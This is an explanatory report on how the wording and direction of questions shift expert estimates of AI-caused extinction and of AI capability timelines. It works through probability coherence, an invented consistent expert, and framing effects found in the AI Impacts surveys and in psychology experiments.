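# How the direction of a question changes expert estimates of AI catastrophe

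## What it means to ask about the same risk in a different direction

There are no past cases of artificial intelligence (AI) destroying humanity, so every estimate of that risk is a judgement. Researchers collect these judgements from AI scientists and experienced forecasters through surveys, panels and tournaments, and some scientists volunteer their own. The estimates depend partly on how the question is asked. An interviewer can name a year and ask for a probability, or name a probability and ask for a year. The interviewer can also start from today and ask what will follow, or suppose that the catastrophe has happened and ask what led to it. Any of these questions can include a condition. In this report, the direction of a question means which quantity the interviewer gives and which the respondent supplies, or whether the respondent reasons forward from the present or back from the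 catastrophe, while the underlying belief stays the same. AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, caused by AI. Some sources use other definitions, which are given where they matter.

### The public estimates of autumn 2026

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other researchers backed the warning, some with numbers. Three figures from those weeks, more than 10%, about 50%, and 70%, are answers to three different questions, though they look like rival answers to one.

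The lowest estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend). In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes word for word, Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The estimate covers ten years, is unconditional, and has no upper limit, so someone who thought the probability was 60% could have written the same sentence.

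Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave the middle figure. In his 3 October essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He set no date for the deaths. The essay describes the next two to ten years as the period in which human choices will settle the outcome, but the outcome itself could come later.

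The 70% figure is second-hand. In the sceptical essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) attributes it to Marcus Williams of OpenAI. It is an estimate of the probability of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Klainerman writes "reportedly" and cites an 11 September article on the news site BeInCrypto, so this figure deserves less trust than the other two.

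Journalists altered the questions within days. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to 10% and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not set. Less than two weeks later, The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) put the 10% and the year 2030 in one headline, perhaps because somebody had joined Hubinger's number to Coxon's date. These small changes in wording matter under the rules of probability.

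### Degrees of belief and the rules that bind them

A subjective probability like this measures how strongly a person believes something. An expert who gives 10% regards the event as being as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. Two experts can study the same evidence, give 10% and 70%, and both reason without error. The estimates can also be rough. Irving disclaimed any precision and meant the coin flip to show how many basic disputes about AI remain open, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* likewise describes a 10% estimate inside an AI laboratory as possible shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone without a settled number has to make one up when asked, so the wording of the question can influence it.

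A person's probabilities at a given time are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. The usual argument for coherence, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that someone with incoherent probabilities would accept bets that are certain to lose money. For example, someone who gives 30% to some AI system passing a certain test by 2030, and 60% to no system passing it, should be willing to sell two tickets, each paying a dollar on one of those outcomes, for 90 cents in total. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the seller loses 10 cents whatever happens. Three rules of probability matter most in comparing estimates of AI risk.

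Every future in which AI has killed everyone by 2030 is also one in which it has done so by 2036, so the probability for 2036 must be at least as high as for 2030. Moving the 10% to 2030 therefore made it a stronger claim, because someone who believes in 10% by 2036 may put the figure for 2030 anywhere from zero to 10%.

A cumulative distribution curve shows, for each year, a person's probability that the event will have happened by then. The curve never falls. If the event may never happen, the curve flattens out below 100%, at the probability that the event ever happens. Irving's 50% is the level at which the curve flattens, and Hubinger's figure is a minimum for the curve's height ten years out.

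The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't (its complement) add up to 100%. The Irish Times column came close to applying this rule when it put the odds of humans still existing in 2030 at almost 90%. The exact complement of "AI has killed everyone" is "AI has not killed everyone", which includes futures in which something else has killed everyone.

The remaining rule connects estimates that carry a condition with estimates that do not. Write C for the catastrophe and H for some other event that bears on it. P(C|H) is the conditional estimate, the probability of C on the assumption that H is true. P(C) is the unconditional estimate, all things considered. Then

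P(C) = P(C|H) × P(H) + P(C|not H) × P(not H).

Williams's reported figure shows how the formula works. Let H be the absence of any regulation or coordinated slowdown, so that P(C|H) is 70% for the next three years. Suppose someone accepts this number, thinks H is 50% likely, and puts the risk at 10% if governments or companies do act. Their unconditional estimate is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 40%. If they thought H was only 20% likely, it would be 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 22%. If they thought H was 50% likely but had no view about the risk if governments or companies act, the unconditional estimate could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. Readers therefore can't infer from the 70% alone how likely Williams thinks extinction is.

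Hubinger put the unconditional risk above 10%, but Maxwell added the words "without proper safeguards" to the estimate. If the 10% held only under that condition, and safeguards have some chance of arriving and would lower the risk, then by the formula the unconditional risk would have to be below 10%.

### An expert whose answers fit together

Now take an invented expert who has a complete and coherent set of beliefs at the end of 2026. She gives a 25% chance to there being no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Her probabilities that AI will have caused human extinction are these:

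| By the end of | If no regulation or slowdown | If regulation or slowdown | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 70% | 2% | 19% |
| 2033 | 76% | 8% | 25% |
| 2036 | 78% | 14% | 30% |
| 2050 | 80% | 28% | 41% |
| Ever | 80% | 40% | 50% |

The last column follows from the other two. For 2029 it is 0.25 × 70% plus 0.75 × 2%, which makes 19%.

She answers 25% when asked a fixed-year question, such as how likely extinction is by the end of 2033. The equivalent fixed-probability question is by what year the chance reaches 25%, and she answers 2033. Both answers describe the same point on her curve. For the next three years, she answers 70% to a question conditional on no regulation or slowdown, and 19% to the unconditional question. If she is asked for the year in which the probability reaches 60%, her only correct answer is that it never does. This problem arises with any event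 that may never happen.

She can also reason backward, by supposing that AI has caused extinction at some point and asking how likely it is that there had been no regulation or slowdown. She gives eventual extinction a 50% chance, and 20 of those 50 percentage points come from futures without regulation or slowdown (0.25 × 80%), so the answer is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Multiplying the 50% chance of extinction by this 40% gives 20%, the same result as multiplying the 25% chance of no regulation or slowdown by the 80% risk of extinction in that case.

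This person could have made all three public statements. She believes extinction is more than 10% likely within ten years, 50% likely with no time limit, and 70% likely within three years if nobody regulates or slows down. So we can't conclude from the three numbers alone that Hubinger, Irving and Williams disagree.

For her, direction cannot matter, because every answer is a reading from the same table. That makes her a useful standard for judging real groups. Suppose that a survey team splits a large number of experts at random, asks one half for the probability of some event by 2050, and asks the other half for the year in which its probability reaches 50%. For a coherent expert, "my probability for 2050 is at least 50%" and "my 50% year is 2050 or earlier" are the same statement. The share of experts who hold it should be equal in the two halves, apart from the luck of the draw. It follows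 that if the median year in one half is 2050, the median probability for 2050 in the other half should be close to 50%. (The median is the middle answer. Averages carry no such guarantee, since a few very distant years can drag an average a long way.)

Random assignment spreads differences of opinion evenly across the groups of experts, so a gap too large to be chance must have another explanation. Such a gap appeared in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, where researchers who received fixed-year questions gave answers that implied later dates for human-level machines than those who received fixed-probability questions. The survey's median estimates of extinction risk also varied with the wording.

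### The three contrasts, and changes in the event itself

Three contrasts in direction matter for AI risk, and each has its own test of coherence. Fixed-year and fixed-probability questions ask about points on the same curve, so their answers have to match. Forward reasoning works from the present to what it might lead to, while backward reasoning works from an assumed outcome to what might have led to it. If both produce an estimate of the same probability, those estimates also have to match. Conditional and unconditional estimates are different quantities, so a wide gap between them may be coherent, as with the invented expert's 70% and 19%. We can detect incoherence between them only when the respondent, or a comparable group, has also estimated the other terms of the formula and its two sides do not match.

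This comparison assumes that both questions are about the same event. Often they are not, and then a difference between the two estimates is not evidence about the effect of direction. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction alongside Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could happen with everyone still alive. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI distinguished the two outcomes in a reply to Hubinger that Zeteo also printed. Wolfe had no probability to offer for literal extinction, but saw a number of ways AI could turn out poorly for humanity.

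Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave several estimates within about a week in November 2026 that make a good test case. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build as fast as they can. In the same talk, he put the chance that misalignment would disrupt the listener's normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage, at "maybe 20 percent." *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on a podcast days later, he put the chance of a takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions.

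The 20% and 10% estimates are for different events. Disruption of normal life covers more than a takeover does, so it should be more likely. The coin-flip estimate differs from the 10% estimate in its condition, and probably in its time horizon too. Wilkins places the coin toss "over the next year or so", but the words quoted from the talk contain no date. If the horizon were one year, the formula would make 0.5 × P(fastest path) part of the 10%, so Christiano would have to think the fastest path at most 20% likely. We can't draw that conclusion without a date.

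### Who answered the surveys

Much of the evidence on how experts answer such questions comes from three research projects. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The respondents were researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the 2023 survey also included researchers who had published in a leading journal. There were 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. They worked in machine learning, and few had a record as forecasters. Much of the survey was about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

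The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts in AI and other fields, such as biological and nuclear risk, and 89 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They forecast alone at first and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another.

The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since the summer of 2025. It surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question in that wave concerned a capability rather than catastrophe, but it shows how readers can overlook the condition attached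 to a timing estimate. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which the institute defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, if it happened at all. The median expert gave an 80% probability that it would happen. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

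The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast but omits that the forecast is conditional. Multiplying by 80% to account for the condition gives probabilities of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional probability therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the group's medians as though one person held them.

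## Asking AI researchers for a chance by a year or a year for a chance

ESPAI offers the best evidence on the two timing questions because the survey team asked comparable groups of researchers both questions in every wave. In the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), respondents were to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." Half then estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI existing to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probability question). The other half estimated the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-year question). Either way, each respondent supplied three points on a cumulative distribution.

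For narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or replacing truck drivers, the fixed years were 10, 20 and 50. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 40 in the HLMI question began as a mistake in 2016, and that they kept it so the survey waves would stay comparable. They randomly assigned equal numbers of respondents to the two forms, and each person answered every timing question in their assigned form. Since nobody answered both, the survey can show a gap between two similar groups but not whether any one person would answer the two forms inconsistently.

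### The gap in three waves

In all three waves, the researchers who gave probabilities implied later dates for HLMI than the researchers who gave years.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) plots a separate curve for each group in the 2016 survey, and measures the gap between them only through a regression of each respondent's own 50% date. After adjusting for gender, citations, seniority and region, respondents who gave years placed HLMI about 29% sooner than those who gave probabilities. (The coefficient is −0.34, with the number of years on a log scale, and the p-value is 0.044. If the form of the question made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time.) The paper reports an effect of the question's form in all its prediction questions and in the pilot studies.

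For the later waves, the table shows how many years ahead each group put a 50% chance of HLMI. The 2022 figures come from a blog post by Grace (2022), who leads the survey, and the 2023 figures come from the paper by Grace and colleagues.

| Wave | Respondents who gave probabilities | Respondents who gave years | Both groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46 years | 29 years | 37 years |
| 2023 | 34 years | 17 years | 24 years |

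In both waves, the two forms of the question gave dates 17 years apart. The combined forecast moved by only 13 years between the waves, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched in that time. A reader who compared the 2022 answers in years (a 50% chance by 2051) with the 2023 answers in probabilities (by 2057) would wrongly conclude that researchers had become more cautious, because the date moved 11 years closer in each form. That kind of mistake is easy to make because surveys of HLMI timing before ESPAI mostly asked for years.

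Misreading may account for a little of the gap. In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell as the dates got later, which is incoherent. A few of them seem to have divided 100% among the three dates, as if the question were about separate periods. The team removed the falling answers, and for seven of these people it also removed answers that added up to 100%. But a respondent who split 100% into rising shares, such as 10%, 30% and 60%, and made no other slip would have stayed in the data. That respondent would look more doubtful about the later dates than they were.

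### The answers before any curve is fitted

The dates in the table depend on curves that the team fitted to each respondent's three points and then averaged. The 2016 medians allow a comparison without the curves. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists them for both groups, and in several cases one group named a year for which the other group gave a probability.

| Event | Years ahead | Probability implied by those who gave years | Median of those who gave probabilities |
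|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can replace truck drivers | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Machines can replace truck drivers | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Machines can replace retail salespeople | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Machines can replace surgeons | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Machines can replace surgeons | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Machines can replace AI researchers | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Machines can replace workers in every occupation | 50 | 10% | 3% |
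| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The last row is the test that the invented expert would pass: the two figures should be about equal, and they are 20 percentage points apart. The groups agree exactly in only one row, on truck drivers at ten years. On surgeons and AI researchers fifty years out, the gap is 40 points. (Researchers in both groups also put the automation of every occupation much later than HLMI, which is a separate puzzle about tasks and jobs.)

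Machine learning expertise does not seem to be the cause. While preparing the 2016 survey, the team tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that these workers also gave consistently later forecasts when they had to supply probabilities, though it does not say by how much. AI Impacts called the evidence for the bias "modest", but based that judgement on the 2016 survey and its pilots. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), in the journal version published in October 2025, reports the same bias in two newer samples, with fixed-year predictions systematically later in both 2022 and 2023.

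### Surveys from 2019 and 2024

In late 2019, another team with some of the same members ran a similar survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). It asked 289 researchers about a slightly easier milestone, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. In a regression much like the 2016 one, the respondents who gave years again expected the milestone sooner. The paper reports a 57% difference, but this treats the coefficient of −0.57 as a percentage. Because the outcome is a logarithm, the coefficient corresponds to dates about 43% closer. The regression also tested many possible influences at once, and the authors warn that none of its significant findings would remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

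In 2019, the same team resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey, and 49 of them answered the original HLMI question again, each in the same form as before. The 27 who gave years had a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while the 22 who gave probabilities had a median of 10% for HLMI within 40 years. These answers imply a wider gap at 40 years than in the full 2016 sample, although groups this small can differ a good deal by luck.

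The two groups' answers also implied different trends in opinion. Among those who gave probabilities, the median for HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% in 2016 to 10% in 2019, and the group's answers as a whole shifted significantly towards later dates (p = 0.03). Among those who gave years, the median date for an even chance moved from 47 years away to 40, but the group's answers as a whole did not change significantly (p = 0.86). Someone who ran only one version of the survey would have reported either growing doubt about HLMI or steady opinion.

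A survey on AI consciousness found a much smaller difference between the two question forms. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers to forecast when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. Among researchers who gave probabilities, the median estimates were 1% for 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Among those who gave years, the medians were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2100 for a 90% chance.

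The usual gap appears at the end of the century, when researchers asked for a chance by a given year gave 70% and the answers from those asked for a year correspond to 90%. The gap is missing in the near term. A straight line between the first group's answers for 2030 and 2050 gives about 18% by 2034, slightly below the second group's 25%. A curve fitted to all respondents, including 825 members of the US public, showed no significant difference between the two forms of the question in the date of a 50% chance (p = 0.88).

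Even the gap at 2100 may be an artefact of the question format. Respondents who had to give years could not answer "never", although AI researchers put a mean chance of 29% (median 10%) on AI never having subjective experience. Someone who gives "never" a 29% chance can't reach a 90% probability by any date, so whatever year they enter for 90% is too early. The authors suspect that this made the answers in years earlier and less reliable.

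### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

The effect is uneven across ESPAI's narrower milestones. In 2016, respondents forecast when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The two groups can be compared at ten years, because everyone who gave probabilities gave one for that horizon. In the medians that AI Impacts lists, the group that gave years was more optimistic for 22 tasks, which is the usual pattern. The group that gave probabilities was more optimistic for four, and the two groups agreed on five. For the remaining task, the Putnam competition, the medians don't show which group was more optimistic at ten years.

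A commenter on an online forum compared ten of these tasks and was not convinced that the effect is systematic, counting five with the usual gap, three ties and two reversals. The count should be four, three and three. Transcribing speech is also a reversal, since the respondents who gave probabilities put 65% on success within ten years, while the other group's answers imply 50%. The ten tasks happened to include three of the only four reversals in the whole set. The doubt is still reasonable for any single task, because between 24 and 52 people forecast each one, split across the two forms. Every respondent also answered for four tasks, so the 32 comparisons are not independent.

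The 2019 survey produced many more reversals. Zhang and colleagues asked about 22 milestones, most of them from the 2016 list, but changed the fixed years to 1, 5 and 10. At ten years, the researchers who gave probabilities were now more often the optimistic group. For a high-grade college history essay, researchers asked for a year put a 50% chance ten years away, while those asked for a probability at ten years gave a median of 85%. The corresponding figures were 50% and 80% for folding laundry, and 50% and 70% for writing simple Python code. Translation and speech transcription still showed the usual gap, with 90% from the group that gave years and 80% from the group that gave probabilities.

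In 2016, the essay question (then about a high-school essay) had produced the opposite result. Respondents who gave years expected a 50% chance within seven years, while those who gave probabilities put only a 25% chance on ten years. The 2019 survey also differed in asking when a milestone would be achieved and made public, and only 11 to 26 people answered each question in each format. But the choice of dates is an obvious possible explanation. Ten years was the nearest date offered in 2016 and the furthest in 2019, and laboratory experiments on similar questions suggest that respondents may take a cue from the range they are shown.

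If that is right, people have no fixed tendency to give later forecasts whenever they supply a probability, and the direction of the gap would depend on which years the survey team picks. For HLMI, every ESPAI wave used years that were near compared with the dates people volunteered. In 2016, the respondents who gave years put a 90% chance of HLMI a century away, while the fixed-year form asked about no date more than 40 years away.

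### Which form has been more accurate

With a gap of 17 years, at least one of the two groups must be wrong about when HLMI will come by a wide margin. The survey teams don't claim to know which. In 2017, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature, so they averaged the results from the two forms, and later survey teams did the same. The dates of some forecasts have now passed, so a partial check is possible.

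The earliest milestones to resolve were games. In July 2019, three years after the survey, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published a program that beat top professionals at poker. The 2016 respondents who gave years had put an even chance on this happening within three years, which was almost exactly right. Those who gave probabilities had put only a 70% chance on it happening within ten years. In March 2020, DeepMind published a system that beat the human benchmark on Atari video games. Both groups had put an even chance of this ten years away, so their estimates were too late by the same amount.

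Angry Birds, a game of knocking down towers with a catapult, had the opposite result. Respondents who gave years expected a 90% chance that machines would beat the best human players within six years, or by mid-2022. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at 90% within ten years. In June 2022, Zhang and colleagues reported that machines had still not done it, but added that no large laboratory may have tried very hard.

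Zhang's team also compared the forecasts with all the resolved milestones at the start of 2022. The 2016 answers to both forms, taken together, implied that about four milestones would have been met by then, but two had been. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the count was strict because it required a public achievement, while the 2016 question had asked only about feasibility. The result therefore favours the form with the later dates only slightly.

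By December 2026 the evidence pointed the other way, most clearly in mathematics. The 2023 forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. In November 2026, three years after the survey, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the Millennium Prize problem P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The 27-year figure combines both groups' answers, so the early date of these proofs doesn't show which form of the question produced the better forecast.

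The ten-year forecasts about mathematics made in 2016 came due in the middle of 2026. One was about when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates. Respondents who gave years put a 10% chance on this within 15 years and a 50% chance within 35, while those who gave probabilities put a 5% chance on it within ten years. Another was about when AI would routinely and autonomously produce theorems worthy of the top journals, which meant thinking of the theorems as well as proving them. The answers in years imply a 10% chance of this within ten years, while the median probability given for the same period was 5%.

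The Putnam task was surely feasible by mid-2026, because a laboratory needed only to be within a year of doing it, and AI went from gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. The theorem task is more debatable because it includes choosing what to prove. If we count it as feasible, we can score the forecasts by a standard measure, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The answers in years score 0.81 and the answers in probabilities 0.90, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The answers in years did better, but both groups were badly wrong, and the form of the question accounts for very little of the error.

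Fast progress could also explain any success of this kind. When AI progresses faster than respondents expect, the form that yields earlier dates will score better, whatever the quality of the thinking behind it. Arbitrarily halving every date would have the same effect. At ten years, the fixed-probability form implied the higher probability for 22 of the 32 tasks and the lower for four. It would have beaten the other form on those 22 tasks and lost on the four if every task had become feasible by mid-2026, and the results would have been reversed if none had.

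We would like to know which form is better calibrated. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Measuring this requires many largely independent events, including plenty that didn't happen. AI milestones are a poor sample because the same advances in language models enabled AI to write essays, answer factual questions and produce computer code at about the same time, so a single surprise about the general pace of progress is counted many times. A fair test would use both forms to collect forecasts in AI and in fields that moved slowly.

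One form of the question could still be better at separating early milestones from late ones, regardless of the overall pace. The 2016 medians show no sign of this for the latest milestones. Both groups placed the same three tasks last: writing a bestselling novel, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition and producing publishable theorems.

The record so far gives good reason to think that researchers' dates for AI capabilities have been too late, whichever way the question was asked, but only weak reason to prefer questions that ask for years. HLMI hasn't arrived, so the forecasts that differ most between the two forms can't be scored yet.

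### Capabilities are not catastrophe

These surveys varied how they asked about timing for capabilities and, in one case, for subjective experience, so none of the findings above is about catastrophe itself. In 2023, ESPAI asked three questions about the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median answer was 5% for future AI advances causing this outcome, 10% for human inability to control AI causing it, and 5% for AI advances causing it within the next 100 years. ESPAI has never asked for the year by which extinction reaches a given probability.

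The 100-year limit does not fill this gap because it changes the event, so a coherent person can give different answers to the two questions. The average is lower for the limited question (14.4%) than for the open one (16.2%), as it should be.

If the effect did carry over, asking for a year would make AI catastrophe look nearer than asking for a probability. But many respondents would have no year to give. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of those who answered ESPAI's extinction questions put the chance at 10% or more. The rest, about half or more, put it below 10%, the lowest of ESPAI's three fixed probabilities, so they would have to answer "never". Some respondents gave that answer about capabilities in 2023, and the team recorded it as 100 million years, but it would be one of the most common answers about extinction.

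The timing gap can still affect estimates of catastrophe indirectly, if they depend on when HLMI arrives. In 2016, the median researcher put a 5% chance on HLMI being extremely bad for humanity in the long run (human extinction, for example). Multiplying that by the chance of HLMI within 40 years gives a 2.5% risk from machines that arrive by 2056 if researchers were asked for years, and a 1.5% risk if they were asked for probabilities.

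## Why the two timing questions get different answers

Psychologists have long studied pairs of questions like ESPAI's, mostly about subjects such as the populations of countries or the age at which a person will die. Their experiments suggest several explanations for the gap. None of the experiments concerned AI, but we can check each explanation against the AI surveys. A full explanation has to account for both the low probabilities in 2016 and the reversal in 2019. In 2016, the probability given for HLMI within 40 years was 30%, while the answers in years implied 50%. For surgeons within ten years, it was 5%, compared with an implied 10%.

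The forecasting literature offers limited help here. In the paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote that earlier work had documented differences between the two forms. They cited a 2013 conference paper by Joe Tidwell, Thomas Wallsten and Don Moore, and a 2016 article by Wallsten and three others, both on probability distributions for continuous quantities in general. Yet AI Impacts writes that it has "not seen this bias elsewhere," referring to the tendency towards later dates. Both statements can be true if the earlier studies found that the two forms produce different curves, but not that one form reliably gives later dates.

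### Naming a value and judging a value

A customer can ask a banker for a range that will contain next year's interest rate with 90% certainty, or propose a range and ask how likely it is to contain the rate. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) uses this example to introduce format dependence, the finding that how well calibrated people's beliefs look depends on the form of the question. Earlier experiments by Peter Juslin and others had found that people were fairly realistic when judging the probability of a given statement, such as that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants. But people are extremely overconfident when they produce ranges themselves, and the ranges they call 100% certain often contain the true value only about 40% of the time.

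Hansson and his co-authors propose an explanation called naive sampling. Someone who doesn't know Burma's population starts from a fact about Burma, such as that it is in Asia, and recalls a few other Asian countries whose populations they do know. They then treat those few as representative of all Asian countries. To judge a proposed range, they count how many of the remembered populations fall inside it. If one of four does, they give the range a 25% chance of containing Burma's population. To produce a 50% range, they pick the populations that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the remembered set.

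People use the same memories for both answers, but small samples affect the answers differently. The share of a small random sample that falls inside a given range is correct on average. The spread of a small sample is too narrow on average, and the whole sample may also lie too high or too low. With four remembered cases and a normal distribution, a range that should hold 50% of the true values holds 39% if the sample is centred correctly, and 34% once off-centre samples are included. The distortion shrinks as people remember more cases, which may be one reason experts are often better calibrated.

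To test this, Hansson and colleagues had 20 students produce ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 ranges each at 50%, 75% and 100% certainty. Another 20 students each saw the ranges that one of the first group had produced, and estimated the probability that each range contained the true population. The students who produced ranges were significantly more overconfident than those who judged them (p = 0.004). The judges were still overconfident by about ten percentage points, although the model had predicted almost no overconfidence. When the judges went on to produce ranges, they became about as overconfident as the first group. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found the same pattern in two more experiments, in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people evaluated ranges instead of producing them.

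Giving a year for a stated probability is like producing a range, while giving a probability for a stated year is like judging one. AI researchers have no earlier arrivals of HLMI to remember, but they might think of how long a few other technologies took, or imagine a few ways the future could go. If naive sampling applies here, researchers who give years will place their 10%, 50% and 90% dates too close together, with the 10% date too late, the 50% date about right and the 90% date too early.

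Naive sampling fits the upper end of the ESPAI curves well. For surgeons, the group that gave years reached 90% at fifty years, while the group that gave probabilities put only 50% on that date. But naive sampling gives no reason for the groups to disagree about the middle of the curve, where HLMI shows a clear gap. At the lower end, it predicts the opposite of what happened. If the first group's 10% date is too late, the second group should give that date more than 10%, but for surgeons it gave 5%. So naive sampling may widen the gap at high probabilities, but it can't move a whole curve later.

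*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared the two forms more directly in a decision analysis experiment. People built probability distributions using a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector that represents a chance. In one method the probability was fixed and people gave values of the uncertain quantity. In the other the values were fixed and people gave probabilities. Fixing the values had a slight but consistent advantage. The answers were more accurate and more precise, and less often broke the rule that a cumulative distribution never falls. Most participants preferred this method, which was also slightly faster.

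Health economists, who often need experts to estimate how well a treatment will work, use both forms. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* mentions one team that fixed the values because the literature suggested that this produces wider uncertainty, as naive sampling would predict. But *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, a set of guidelines with its own experiments, found that both forms represent an expert's uncertainty equally well. It reports some preference for fixed values when experts place chips into bins to show how likely each range is.

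On this evidence, the question form that gave later dates in ESPAI might deserve slightly more trust. But its advantage is small and was found on quantities quite unlike the date of HLMI. Even if a method produces a better-shaped probability curve, that curve could still be decades too late.

### The listed numbers and the order of the boxes

People's estimates move towards numbers they have just seen, an effect known as anchoring. In a classic demonstration published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, spun it, and then asked participants what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Numbers in an expert survey should have a stronger effect, because respondents may reasonably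 assume that the survey team chose them for a reason.

Such a cue may be why the gap reversed in 2019, when ten years had become the last date on the list instead of the first. For HLMI, however, the list was 10, 20 and 40 years, so 40 years should have looked late and received a high probability, but it received only 30%. If the range of the list did influence researchers, the gap would have been even wider without that influence.

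The fixed-probability form also uses a list of values (10%, 50% and 90%). Asking for a 90% date suggests that there is one, so people who doubt that the event will ever happen give dates that are too early, as in the survey on AI consciousness. This effect would push the answers in years in the observed direction, most strongly for events that might never happen. The 2016 medians are broadly consistent with this. The groups agreed about truck drivers at ten years but were 40 percentage points apart on AI researchers at fifty years. The effect can't explain why the gap reversed for several tasks in 2019.

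Respondents can also anchor on their own earlier answers. Prava, Clemen and colleagues studied this in surveys that experts fill in without an interviewer (*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, 2016). Their model treats each reported probability as a weighted average of the expert's belief, an even split over the options, and two anchors from previous answers. They fitted it to two sets of expert answers and found that the bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same page, and that careful questionnaire design did not remove it.

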